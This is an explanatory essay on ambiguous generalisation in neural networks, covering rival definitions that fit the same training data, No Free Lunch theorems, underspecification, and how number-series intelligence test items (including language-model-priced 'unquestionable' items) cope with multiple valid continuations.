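# Ambiguous generalisation in neural networks: when is an unexpected output an error, and when does it follow a different definition?

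## Why training examples never settle what a category is

Ambiguous generalisation occurs when the examples a neural network learns from fit more than one rule, and those rules disagree about new inputs. A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photo, into an output, such as the word "cat", using many adjustable numbers called weights. To make a network that tells cats from dogs, engineers label a collection of photos rather than writing the rule themselves. They then train the network by running a procedure that adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs match the labels. If the network later gives an odd answer on a new photo, it may have failed, or it may have consistently applied a different rule that fits every training photo as well as the one the engineers had in mind.

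*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines a classifier as a function that gives a label to every possible input, and a learning algorithm as a procedure that takes a finite list of labelled examples and returns a classifier. One of its illustrations is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 labelled images, each 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes that include frogs, ships and trucks. A classifier for CIFAR-10 has to label every possible image of that size, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of those.

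So training always goes beyond the examples and yields a definition of the category, which is a rule that assigns every possible input to a class, including inputs nobody has seen. The intended definition is the rule that the model's builders or testers wanted it to follow. The adopted definition is the rule that best describes how the trained model treats inputs, if there is a stable one.

A test input is one that played no part in training, and a network generalises to the extent that it gets test inputs right. The usual check is to hold back some of the collected photos, train on the rest, and count the mistakes on the held-back ones. Classical theory supports this check if the training inputs and the later inputs come independently from the same source. Often they don't, as when a network trained on one hospital's scans is used at another hospital with a different scanner. Such a difference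 between the kinds of input in training and those that come later is called a distribution shift.

### The red pixel

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) illustrates the problem with a very small distribution shift. A network trains on photos of cats and dogs, all of which happen to have a red top-left pixel, until it does extremely well on photos of that kind. Then someone shows it a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow.

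If every training photo has a red top-left pixel, at least two definitions fit the photos. The intended one is to answer "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs. Another is to give those same answers when the top-left pixel is red and the opposite answers when it is not.

| Photo | Intended definition | Reversed if the pixel is not red |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel | dog | dog |
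| Cat, yellow pixel | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | dog | cat |

Training covers only the top two rows, where the columns agree. The columns are rival definitions, meaning rules that agree on all the examples given but disagree on some other input. Any photo with a yellow pixel is a separating input, one on which the rival definitions give different answers. Testing on held-back photos or adding a million more from the same source doesn't help, because those photos have red pixels too.

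It would be natural to object that the reversed rule is absurdly contrived. Aaronson and colleagues point out that it is nearly as easy to represent in a neural network as the intended one. If $x$ is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and $y$ is 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one, the intended definition outputs $x$, while the rival outputs $x \oplus y$ ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. That is one extra operation. They also grant that nobody seriously expects a practical system to fail in this way. The expectation is surely right, but it cannot come from the photos, which fit both rules. It has to come from some further principle about which rules a learner falls back on. (Their own proposal is a theorem about rules that depend on few features, and they present the example as a modern form of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about the invented colour word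 "grue".)

### Counting the definitions that fit

The reversed rule is one of many that fit the training photos. "Call everything a cat unless the pixel is red" also fits, and so does any other policy for yellow pixels. When the set of possible inputs is finite, one can count exactly how many definitions fit.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it smells. These three yes-or-no features make $2^3 = 8$ possible bowls. Suppose the taster has tried six of them. Each of the other two could be tasty or not, so four complete definitions of "tasty oatmeal" still fit. Any method of predicting the two untried bowls, careful or silly, will be right about both under one of these definitions, right about exactly one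 bowl under two of them, and wrong about both under the last.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a general counting argument in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and the learner has observed the correct output for $m$ of the inputs. Each of the $n-m$ unobserved inputs could still have any of the $k$ outputs, independently of the others, so exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the observations. If we fix the output of one unobserved input, the other $n-m-1$ are still free, which leaves $k^{n-m-1}$ functions whichever output we chose. So for every input outside the training set, the definitions that fit the observations split evenly among the possible outputs, with a share of $1/k$ for each.

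Their worked case uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, both as inputs and as outputs, so $n = k = 19$. Arithmetic wraps around: after 18 comes 0 again, as on a clock with nineteen hours (mathematicians write "mod 19"). The learner sees three examples:

$$f(4) = 4, \quad f(8) = 8, \quad f(11) = 11.$$

The examples leave sixteen inputs open, including 0, so $19^{16}$ functions fit them, about 288 quintillion. Exactly $19^{15}$ of these, about 15 quintillion, give $f(0) = 0$, and the same number give each of the other values from 1 to 18. Nearly everyone will still answer that $f(0)$ is 0, because they follow the rule $f_1(x) = x$.

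Most of these functions look like random tables of numbers, but some have tidy formulas. One is

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}.$$

At 4, 8 and 11, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and $f_2$ agrees with $f_1$. At 0 the product is $(-4)(-8)(-11) = -352$, which is 9 more than $-361 = -19 \times 19$, so $f_2(0) = 9$. Since 19 is prime, the product is zero modulo 19 only at the three observed points, so the two rules give different outputs at all sixteen other inputs.

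A statistician might reply that $f_1$ belongs to a much smaller family. There are only $19^2 = 361$ straight-line rules $a_1x + a_0$ in this arithmetic, against $19^4 = 130{,}321$ rules with terms up to $x^3$, and a small family is less likely to contain a rule that fits the data by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that $f_2$ also belongs to a family of 361, the rules of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. This family is rigged, because they built it after looking at the data. But without a prior preference for straight lines, the two positions are formally symmetric. A learner that considers only straight lines does well if the truth is $f_1$ and badly if it is $f_2$, and the reverse holds for a learner that considers only these cubics. A learner can use the size of a family to judge how far to trust a good fit, but not to choose which family to start from.

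### What the count rules out

Results of this type are called No Free Lunch theorems, and the computer scientist David Wolpert published the best-known ones in the 1990s. Nearly everyone takes them as a lesson about inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one definition over others that fit the examples equally well. A learner without one would have to treat all $19^{16}$ functions alike, and could only guess $f(0)$ at random from nineteen values. Any learner that does better has a bias, whether or not its designers chose it. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that the transformer, the general-purpose network design behind current language models, succeeds at text, images and sound because its inductive biases happen to suit those problems, so its success doesn't mean it has escaped the theorems.

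Some people draw a much stronger conclusion, that all learning methods are equally good. Wolpert (2020) gives a striking version of it in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* Scientists commonly choose between methods by cross-validation, which means testing each one on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. A scientist using anti-cross-validation would keep the one that does worst. Across all possible target functions, this scientist would win as often as one using cross-validation.

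The theorem is correct, but it depends on giving every possible target function the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely whatever the seen cases look like, then the seen cases carry no information about the unseen ones, and no method can use them. They see no reason to accept this assumption. Their weaker alternative, which needs no weighting, is that for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly while another such learner does well. This means that no learner is universal, but it doesn't follow that all learners are equally good in the actual world.

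Wolpert uses the even weighting as a mathematical tool and does not recommend it as a picture of the world either. But he cautions that showing that real problems are not spread evenly over all functions is not enough to choose a method. One also has to show that the unevenness favours that method.

Some biases are better than others for the problems people have. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured how far real data can be compressed. If someone labelled a large dataset at random, almost certainly no short program could reproduce the labels. But the labels in real datasets, including CIFAR-10, can be compressed to far less than their raw length, which let the researchers reject the hypothesis of random labelling with extremely high confidence. They also took networks designed for photographs, trained them on tables of airline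 delays and advertising clicks formatted as images, and found that the networks still generalised. Real problems tend to have short descriptions, and networks tend to learn rules that do too.

A general leaning towards short descriptions helps less with the red pixel than one might hope. It rules out the quintillions of random-looking functions, but it does not obviously rule out alternatives that are nearly as simple as the intended definition, such as $x \oplus y$, which is only a little longer than $x$.

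### Why a good record does not supply the missing reason

Experience seems able to close the gap. Engineers have trained a great many image classifiers, and if corner pixels often determined whether an image counted as a cat or a dog, somebody would have noticed. A learner could therefore learn its bias from past problems, which is called meta-learning.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to a series of learning problems. Suppose there are $N$ problems, each with its own correct function from $n$ inputs to $k$ outputs, so that each problem has $k^n$ possible functions. Predicting the correct function for each problem is itself a learning task, with $N$ inputs (the problems) and $k^n$ outputs (the functions), so the earlier result still holds. Even if the learner is given the entire correct function for each of the first $m$ problems, each possible function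 for problem $m+1$ is consistent with exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ ways of continuing the series, so the first $m$ problems don't favour any of them.

If a thousand past classifiers ignored the corner pixel, that fits the claim that classifiers ignore the corner pixel. It fits equally well the claim that the first thousand classifiers ignore it and the next one does not. Preferring the first claim already requires a bias about how a series of problems continues.

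In a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, natural selection can make use of a bias in the starting population but cannot produce one from an even start. The model tests whether evolution could solve the problem, since it began with organisms that knew nothing and produced animals that learn very well. Each creature carries one fixed function that maps each of the nineteen numbers to one of the nineteen. Each day one number $x$ comes up, and only the creatures whose function returns $x$ itself survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so every creature alive on the fourth morning has a perfect record. If the original population contained all functions in equal proportion, one in nineteen of these creatures survives the fourth day, whatever new number comes up, which is the rate expected by chance. If simple functions were more common from the start, as they might be where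 simple chemical arrangements form more easily than intricate ones, the creatures do better than chance.

The argument descends from one David Hume made in the eighteenth century, that using past success to show that the past is a guide to the future assumes what it sets out to show. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds Goodman's refinement, that someone who accepts that the future will resemble the past must still choose in which respects. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a reply from philosophers of science who deny that induction needs one grand assumption about nature. On this view, each inference relies on its own local assumption, for instance that the colour of a corner pixel is unrelated to which animal is in the picture. The local assumption needs support too, and that support will rest on further assumptions, so a regress replaces the circular argument. But Sterkenburg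 and Grünwald think this is much closer to how real inquiry works. The practical lesson they draw is that many standard methods take both data and a set of assumptions from the user, and that a method can be proved to do well relative to those assumptions.

An engineer is sensible to trust past experience with corner pixels. But that trust rests on an assumption the engineer brings to the photos, and that assumption isn't part of a network unless its design or data puts it there.

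### Noise, wrong labels and overfitting

Machine learning has other troubles that can produce the same symptom, an unexpected answer on a new input, and they have different cures.

Noise is a different problem from ambiguity about the category. Sterkenburg and colleagues imagine a classifier that judges mangoes at a market by colour and softness alone. Two mangoes can match on both features and still differ in taste. No definition based on those features gets both mangoes right, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, and more examples only improve its estimate of how likely a mango of a given colour and softness is to taste good. In the red-pixel case, every photo has a definite right answer and the intended definition makes no mistakes, but more photos from the same source would fit the competing definitions equally well.

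Wrong labels are a different problem. If an annotator labels a photo of a dog "cat", the intended definition no longer fits the data, because it disagrees with that example. Someone can find and correct the mistake by looking at the photo again. In the red pixel case there is nothing to correct, since all the labels are true.

Overfitting is the trouble people most often confuse with ambiguity. A model overfits when it matches its training examples closely and does much worse on fresh inputs from the same source. An extreme case would be a program that memorises its training photos and tosses a coin for every other photo. It scores 100% in training and about 50% on held-back photos, so the standard test exposes it at once. The reversed-pixel rule scores 100% on both. (A perfect score in training is not in itself a sign of overfitting. Sterkenburg and colleagues take as their starting point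 the puzzling fact that modern networks often fit their training data perfectly and still generalise well.)

The held-back test cannot distinguish between these definitions, and the problem is not limited to toy examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good held-back scores. They repeatedly trained models for tasks in vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights. The models' scores on held-back data stayed about the same, but their results differed on specially designed tests. Because results in medical imaging vary between seeds, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims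 of Model Superiority* (2025) calls for stronger evidence before anyone declares one model better than another.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the wrong rule scores better on the training data. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. This is a shortcut, a definition that works on the training inputs through a feature the designers did not mean to use. The ink may also have carried information that the skin in the picture did not, in which case a model that ignored it would have scored worse in training. The red pixel, by contrast, is the same in every photo, so neither rule scores better in training than the other.

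In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. They deliberately chose the one million training strings so that "count the brackets" and "check the nesting" both fit all of them. Every string to accept had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, and every string to reject had neither property. Each network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that, like ")(", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested. One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule would predict. Another rejected most of them. A small third group classified them by the first bracket alone. Those networks cannot have used that rule on ordinary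 strings, because it would wrongly accept half of the strings that should be rejected.

Suppose a network is trained on photos of cats and dogs that all have a red corner pixel, and it then answers "dog" to a photo of a cat with a yellow one. This one answer doesn't show which definition the network learned, since a program that tossed a coin would give it half the time. But if further photos show that the network reverses its answer whenever the pixel is not red, it follows a definition that agrees with every training example. Calling its answer wrong therefore requires a standard other than those examples.

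## "Continue the sequence" questions and their missing uniqueness

In some intelligence test questions, a candidate sees a few numbers or letters, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and has to supply the next one. These questions have the same gap, because many rules fit the given terms but produce different next terms. Psychologists were arguing about this by the 1950s. They and computer scientists have tried remedies ranging from printing the permitted rules on the question paper to requiring the question to meet a mathematical condition.

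### Any number can come next

The expected answer to 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, because the $n$th term seems to be $2n$. But consider the rule

$$a_n = 2n + c(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4).$$

The rule $2n + c(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$ gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four terms whatever $c$ is, because one of the brackets is always zero. When $n$ is 5, the brackets multiply to $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$, so the fifth term is $10 + 24c$. This equals any chosen answer $A$ when $c = (A-10)/24$. For 17, $c$ is $7/24$ and the sequence runs 2, 4, 6, 8, 17, 47, 119. Every term is a whole number even though $c$ is a fraction, because the product of four consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 24.

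Some polynomial passes through any finite list of values, so a sequence can be continued with any numbers and still follow a rule. The cubic rule that Ebtekar and colleagues set against $f(x) = x$ relies on this. *What's the Next Number?*, a post on the mathematics blog ThatsMaths, credits a general version of the method to Carl Linderholm's light-hearted book *Mathematics Made Difficult* (1971). The post continues the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 with 50, 30, 20, 40 and gives a single polynomial that fits all eight numbers. It also warns that a candidate who reasons like this in an IQ test may score badly.

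Nobody would think of these polynomials without choosing the answer first, but some other continuations come up in ordinary mathematics. One example is the number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of $n$ points on its edge and no three lines cross at the same spot inside the circle. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31 rather than 32.

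The count starts from one region, the whole disc. Each line adds one region, and so does each crossing of two lines. There are $\binom{n}{2}$ pairs of points and therefore that many lines. Every set of four points produces exactly one crossing, so there are $\binom{n}{4}$ crossings:

$$R(n) = 1 + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{4}.$$

For six points this is $1 + 15 + 15 = 31$, and for seven it is $1 + 21 + 35 = 57$. The formula matches doubling for the first five terms and differs from it at every later term. Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, describe a program that writes number-series questions. One of their sample items gives these five terms, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, with 32 as the correct answer.

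### How test makers settle on one answer

In the 1950s Richard Lampkin criticised the use of such questions to select and place scientific staff. He objected that an item may have more than one solution, that routine procedures would usually solve the items, and that nobody can accurately predict success in a creative field such as science. Helmstadter replied in *Usefulness of Test Items That Involve Finding a Pattern in Data* (1955), a research memorandum of the Educational Testing Service, an American test publisher. Helmstadter argued that when an item has several solutions, one can still pick out the best by applying "a few rules that most scientists would apply", and that an item can help to predict performance without a single solution, though having one is desirable. Helmstadter added that using routine procedures may itself be relevant to the job, and that mental tests, though imperfect,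 had so far given the most accurate predictions available.

Appealing to what most scientists would do makes the answer depend on the people reading the numbers. This is plausible for 2, 4, 6, 8, but it helps less when two rules are equally good. Strannegård, Nizamani and colleagues give the sequence 4, 7, 12, 20 in *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models*. Adding the last two terms and then 1 produces 12 and 20, and gives 33 next. Multiplying the difference between the last two terms by 4 also produces 12 and 20, but gives 32 next. Both formulas have length 5 in the paper's notation, so a scientist who prefers shorter rules still cannot choose between them.

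One remedy is to tell candidates which rules the author may have used. MITRE's *Inductive Reasoning Battery for a High Ability Population* does this for series of eight numbers. Every series uses one or more of three operations: adding or subtracting a constant of at most 20, adding the two previous terms, and summing the digits of a number. In the series 10, 11, 13, 17, 25, 32, 37, 47, for example, each term is the previous one plus the sum of its digits, so the next is $47 + 11 = 58$. MITRE tells candidates that each item has exactly one solution and that answers derived from any other principle earn no credit. These instructions give candidates an inductive bias that rules out the polynomials and the circle, but they also reduce an open search to a search through a short list.

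Multiple-choice options narrow the question less than they seem to. If the options after 2, 4, 6, 8 are 9, 10, 12 and 15, some value of $c$ still produces each of them. The options help by leaving out answers that a sensible person might reach by another rule. For example, if a test offers 24, 30, 32 and 36 after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, anyone who counted the regions of a divided circle and got 31 will find their answer missing and reconsider. This only works if the test's author thought of the rival rule or happened to leave out its answer.

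Many tests do neither. Strannegård and colleagues report that the manuals commonly contain instructions to find the number that "fits the pattern", with examples of what that means. They remark that the answer is unique in the sense that no other number earns points.

Test makers can also check whether the scores show the patterns expected of an ability test. Loe and colleagues built their program around five mental operations that they thought solvers use, such as noticing that two sequences alternate or that the steps between terms are growing. They gave people items from eleven of the program's templates and a 16-question general ability test. The two sets of scores were moderately to highly correlated, and each of the five operations helped predict how hard an item was.

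That is good evidence for the test as a whole, and it is the kind Helmstadter's defence depends on, but it cannot show that a particular item has only one good answer. One sample item is 1, 2, 4, 7. The steps are 1, 2 and 3, so the official answer is 11. Adding the last two terms and then 1 also fits, and gives 12. Adding the last three terms gives 13. A candidate who answers 12 loses the mark, but if few candidates do so, the correlation hardly changes.

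### Finding a rule, or finding the author's rule

A correct answer might show that the candidate can find a pattern in the terms, or that they can guess which one the author had in mind.

The strongest support for the rule-finding reading comes from *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020), which tested a program that takes any series of observations and looks for a unified set of general laws to explain it. Its designers did not build it for intelligence tests, and the only special knowledge they gave it for letter series was the order of the alphabet, but it reached human-level performance on these series. If a general-purpose program can find the official answers, those answers are not arbitrary conventions among test writers. The program did have a strong bias, however. For instance, its laws could not mention particular objects, which kept it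 from making special cases.

Results from a computer program also support the author-guessing reading. Strannegård and colleagues point out that the sequence 1, 2 could continue with 1 (repeating), 2 (mirroring), 3 (counting) or 4 (doubling). They conclude that such problems are not strictly mathematical and depend partly on the person solving them. They therefore based their solver, SeqSolver, on a model of a person. It searches for short formulas and rejects any whose arithmetic would overload a good human working memory. They developed it on two IQ tests and tested it on a third, where it solved 28 of the 38 number-sequence problems. The mathematics packages Mathematica and Maple solved 9 each, and WolframAlpha solved 12.

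SeqSolver contains far less mathematics than those packages but is better suited to the questions people are likely to ask. When several formulas fit, it picks the shortest, breaking ties in favour of one that covers the whole sequence rather than every second or third term, then one that uses earlier terms rather than the position number, and finally the one that predicts the smallest next value. Changing the order of these criteria lowered the score. For the sequence 4, 7, 12, 20, the last criterion decides the answer, which is 32, though there is no obvious mathematical reason to prefer the smaller number.

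Knowing the question formats can also help. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) discusses a program based on the observation that most IQ questions fall into a few types, such as filling in a missing letter or number.

On most items the two readings predict the same answer, because the item's author also finds short rules natural. They differ on 4, 7, 12, 20. Someone who answers 33 has found a rule as good as the one that gives 32, but gets no credit if the scoring key lists 32. A series question measures rule-finding only to the extent that no equally good rule gives a different answer.

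### Unquestionable items

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built this requirement into a test in 1998. Their C-test (C for comprehension) consists of letter series generated by programs in a very small programming language. An item's difficulty increases with the length of the shortest program that produces its series. They admitted only "unquestionable" items, for which all the rules of near-minimal complexity that fit the shown terms give the same continuation.

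Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives the condition an exact form. Let $c(p)$ be the cost of a program $p$, which for the original test is roughly its length. Let $p^*$ be the cheapest program that generates the whole intended sequence, let $L$ be the number of terms the candidate sees, and let $\delta$ be a tolerance. The item is unquestionable at $L$ if every program $q$ that reproduces the first $L$ terms and satisfies

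$$c(q) \leq c(p^*) + \delta$$

also gives the intended next terms. One cheap program that continues differently is enough to disqualify the item.

Hernández-Orallo's example of a rejected item is a, b, b, c, c. Two short rules fit it:

| Rule | Terms 1–5 | Term 6 | Term 7 | Term 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $n$th letter $n$ times | a, b, b, c, c | c | d | d |
| One a, then each letter twice | a, b, b, c, c | d | d | e |

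The rules have similar lengths, so both fall within the tolerance, and the five letters do not determine whether c or d comes next. By contrast, the sequence a, b, c, a passes because every short program that fits it continues with b. Showing more of the sequence usually fixes a rejected item. A sixth letter would eliminate one of the two rules in the table.

SeqSolver needed tie-breaking preferences because it had to answer every item on the test. A test maker can instead discard items with tied answers. The C-test's condition would exclude the sequence 4, 7, 12, 20 if one measures complexity by formula length.

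The condition can also rule out the polynomial that gives 17 after 2, 4, 6, 8. Its formula has to include the product of four brackets and the constant 7/24, and if these add more than $\delta$ to its length, it doesn't count as a rival. The circle formula is a closer case. It is longer than "keep doubling" in ordinary notation, so whether 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 passes depends on how large $\delta$ is. Rules excluded this way still fit the shown terms, but the test maker has chosen to disregard them because of their length.

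### Pricing rules with a language model

Hernández-Orallo's 2026 version, C-test ONE, replaces the small programming language with ordinary English. A rule is now a phrase such as "the odd numbers", and a language model sets its price. Such a model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. For a phrase with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the cost in bits is

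$$c(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(s_i \mid s_1 \dots s_{i-1}).$$

A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. A phrase whose three tokens have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16 takes $2 + 1 + 4 = 7$ bits. Familiar phrases take fewer bits than peculiar ones. Hernández-Orallo calls the model that supplies the probabilities the reference machine, and used three small models in turn, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning. Gemini 3.6 Flash generated the sequences and the rival rules, and computed the sequence each rule produces.

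Anyone can add an exception to a rule, as in "the odd numbers, but 40 in sixth place", and if these patched rules counted as rivals, no item would ever pass. Hernández-Orallo therefore sets the tolerance $\delta$ to the fewest bits the reference machine needs to express an exception clause. This is 20.6 bits for Qwen3-14B, 22.7 for Qwen3-8B and 16.3 for Phi-4-reasoning. Adding an exception uses up the whole tolerance, so the patched rule no longer counts as a rival.

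Any series also fits a rule that lists the shown terms and then gives something else. The description of this rule gets longer with every extra term, while "the odd numbers" stays the same length, so a preference for shorter descriptions excludes the listing rule once the series is long enough.

For example, one item begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and keeps taking terms in turn from Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. The ratings start again after three stars. The first thirteen terms include four tastes (sweet, sour, salty and bitter), and the fourteenth term is "umami". The shortest description of this rule is 131.5 bits under Qwen3-14B, and any rival rule of up to 152.1 bits blocks the item. After five terms, three rivals were within that limit, including one that repeats the five terms, at 138.9 bits. After thirteen terms, the shortest rival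 was 165.0 bits, so the item passed.

Gemini produced 151 items, of which 107 gave the same sequence each time it ran the rule. Under Qwen3-14B, 71 of these 107 were unquestionable at one of the lengths tried. About a third of the well-defined puzzles therefore remained ambiguous by this standard, even though a capable model wrote them.

A further filter kept the 51 items that the reference machine could continue with the help of some description. An item's difficulty score is the number of bits in the shortest description that works, given the terms already shown, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the machine used. For the tastes item, the successful hint was "5 basic tastes", at 31.6 bits. Qwen3-14B used 1,184 tokens, which adds 10.2 bits, for a difficulty of 41.8.

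Hernández-Orallo then gave the items to twelve language models, from the small OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B up to Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had three attempts at the next five terms of each item and had to get all five right. The average success rate was 82% on items below 50 bits and 10% on items above 190 bits. Over the 51 items, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that every harder item had a lower success rate. The models' abilities on this scale had a rank correlation of +0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and covers ten of the twelve models.

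These correlations support the difficulty scale, but they are weak evidence that each item has only one good answer. In his own later check, Hernández-Orallo found that three of the 51 certified items had a simpler reading than the intended one. One used Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it) with only the last digit kept. The first five are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, so the visible terms gave no sign that the rule drops digits. In another, the models continued "Mary had a little lamb" with the rest of the nursery rhyme, but the intended rule gave a different continuation. Removing the three faulty items only moved the correlation from −0.79 to −0.84.

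The faults came to light because the models gave the same "wrong" continuation. They also reveal a weakness in the method. Unquestionability is a claim about every simple rule, but the procedure checks only the rivals that somebody proposes. Gemini supplied up to six at each length, and Hernández-Orallo found that using fewer would hardly ever have changed a verdict. But because these rivals all came from one model, they could all miss the same alternatives. Hernández-Orallo suggests adding the reference machine's own unaided continuation to the list, which might well have caught the nursery rhyme.

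The tastes item is a subtler case, which the models got right on 14 of 36 attempts. Their most common mistake was to go back to "sweet" after "bitter". Hernández-Orallo takes the item to test for knowledge of a fifth basic taste, which is a fair account of why it is hard. But "cycle through these four tastes" also fits all thirteen terms, and Qwen3-14B followed that rule when its only hint was "basic tastes". Gemini used five tastes when it ran the rule from the same two words. A model that answers "sweet" may lack knowledge of the fifth taste, but its answer still follows a rule that fits the terms.

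### A test without the condition

In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues start from much the same mathematics but do not require unquestionability. They want a measure of machine intelligence that does not depend on human questions and expected answers, because they think human-centred tests lead to circular reasoning. One of their tasks is to predict the last digit of a sequence. On binary sequences with a recursive pattern, the best of three forecasting models was right 70% of the time, and the other two barely reached 50%, the rate expected from guessing. In another task, language models could write any formula or program that reproduces a given sequence. As the sequences became more complex, the models tended to output the sequence itself.

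Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences and doesn't require them to be unquestionable, so it allows rival continuations. It also treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination. Hernández-Orallo argues that it is unsurprising for models to answer with the equivalent of "print the sequence" in such a narrow setting. The journal accepted *SuperARC* in May 2026, before this criticism appeared, so the paper contains no reply to it.

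The criticism applies most strongly to the digit-prediction task, where a digit marked wrong may follow from a rule as short as the official one. It applies less to the program-writing task, because a scorer can accept every program that reproduces the sequence and compare their lengths.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues could also reply using the theory they rely on, which defines the best prediction by weighting every program that fits the sequence, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. This can give a best prediction even when no single rule stands out. But if that prediction has only 55% of the weight, the examiner learns very little by marking the other digit wrong.

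### Which language, and how short a sequence

The length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. By a standard theorem, changing the language changes the complexity of a sequence by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as the length of a program that translates one language into the other. When a sequence has only a few terms, this amount can exceed every difference in length between the candidate rules.

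Strannegård and colleagues used formulas that counted positions from 0, so the sequence 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 was $n \cdot n$, which has length 3, while 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 needed $(n+1)\cdot(n+1)$, which has length 7. Few people would call the second sequence more than twice as complicated as the first. They fixed this mismatch by letting the count start anywhere from −9 to 9.

Hernández-Orallo responds by choosing a language deliberately. A language model reflects a great deal of human culture, so what is simple for it should be roughly what people find natural, though Hernández-Orallo acknowledges a tilt towards English and Western culture. The choice of model affected which items passed. Under the three reference machines, 71, 76 and 80 of the 107 items were unquestionable. The tastes item passed at thirteen terms under both Qwen models but failed at that length under Phi-4-reasoning. Yet the ranking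 of the twelve models was nearly the same under all three machines, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99.

So the objection hardly affects the rankings, but it considerably weakens claims about individual items, which is where candidates lose marks. A candidate who has never heard of Michelin stars has a different list of simple rules from the examiner's. The author-guessing reading was right to that extent, because an item can be unquestionable only among people, or machines, with enough knowledge in common.

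The other difficulty is that when a sequence is short, the rule may be longer than the sequence itself. Nearly everyone continues 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 with 13, the next prime number. But in a minimal programming language, a program that finds primes by testing for divisors is longer than one that prints those five numbers and then prints 1 for ever, so a solver who strictly minimised program length would answer 1.

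Under Hernández-Orallo's definition, five primes would still be a questionable item in such a language. The definition implies that the simplest rule for an unquestionable item must be simpler than the plain listing by at least $\delta$. One remedy is to show more primes, since the listing grows with each one and the prime-finding program does not. Another is to use a language that already has a word for primes.

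With typical figures for Qwen3-14B, listing the terms takes about 121 bits plus 4 for each term, or roughly 142 bits for five terms. A rule is then shorter by the required margin if it takes no more than about 121 bits, and a phrase as common as "the prime numbers" should take far fewer. (Most of the listing's bits are a fixed overhead for the wording that introduces the list, so the comparison partly depends on that wording.) This way of choosing a rule works here because mathematicians named the primes long ago, so the answer again depends on the language.

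People have a simpler reason to ignore the listing, which is that they know nobody would ask the question without a rule in mind.

### The parallel with a trained network

The terms shown in a sequence question correspond to a network's training examples, and the rules that produce them are rival definitions. The next position is an input outside the training set, and it is a separating input if the rules disagree there. The official answer follows from the intended definition. If the sequence is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, whatever makes a solver think of doubling before counting the regions of a divided circle is an inductive bias. A solver who answers 31 has got none of the shown terms wrong, just as the network that reverses its answer for a yellow corner pixel gets every training photo right.

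The parallel breaks down because a test-taker can also reason about the person who wrote the question. Someone who wanted 31 would have shown the sixth term or mentioned a circle. Someone with a polynomial and the constant 7/24 in mind would be playing a trick, and trick questions are rare in intelligence tests. So the test-taker can use both the terms and the fact that somebody chose them for a purpose as evidence.

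The procedure that trains an image classifier uses only the photos and their labels. It doesn't account for why the engineers collected those photos or what they would say about a yellow pixel.

Language models fall somewhere in between. Their training text includes many puzzles with answers, written by people for people, so they can learn the habits of puzzle writers. The models that continued with "Mary had a little lamb" probably gave the answer most people would have given, which the scoring key counted as wrong.

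## What makes two things the same type

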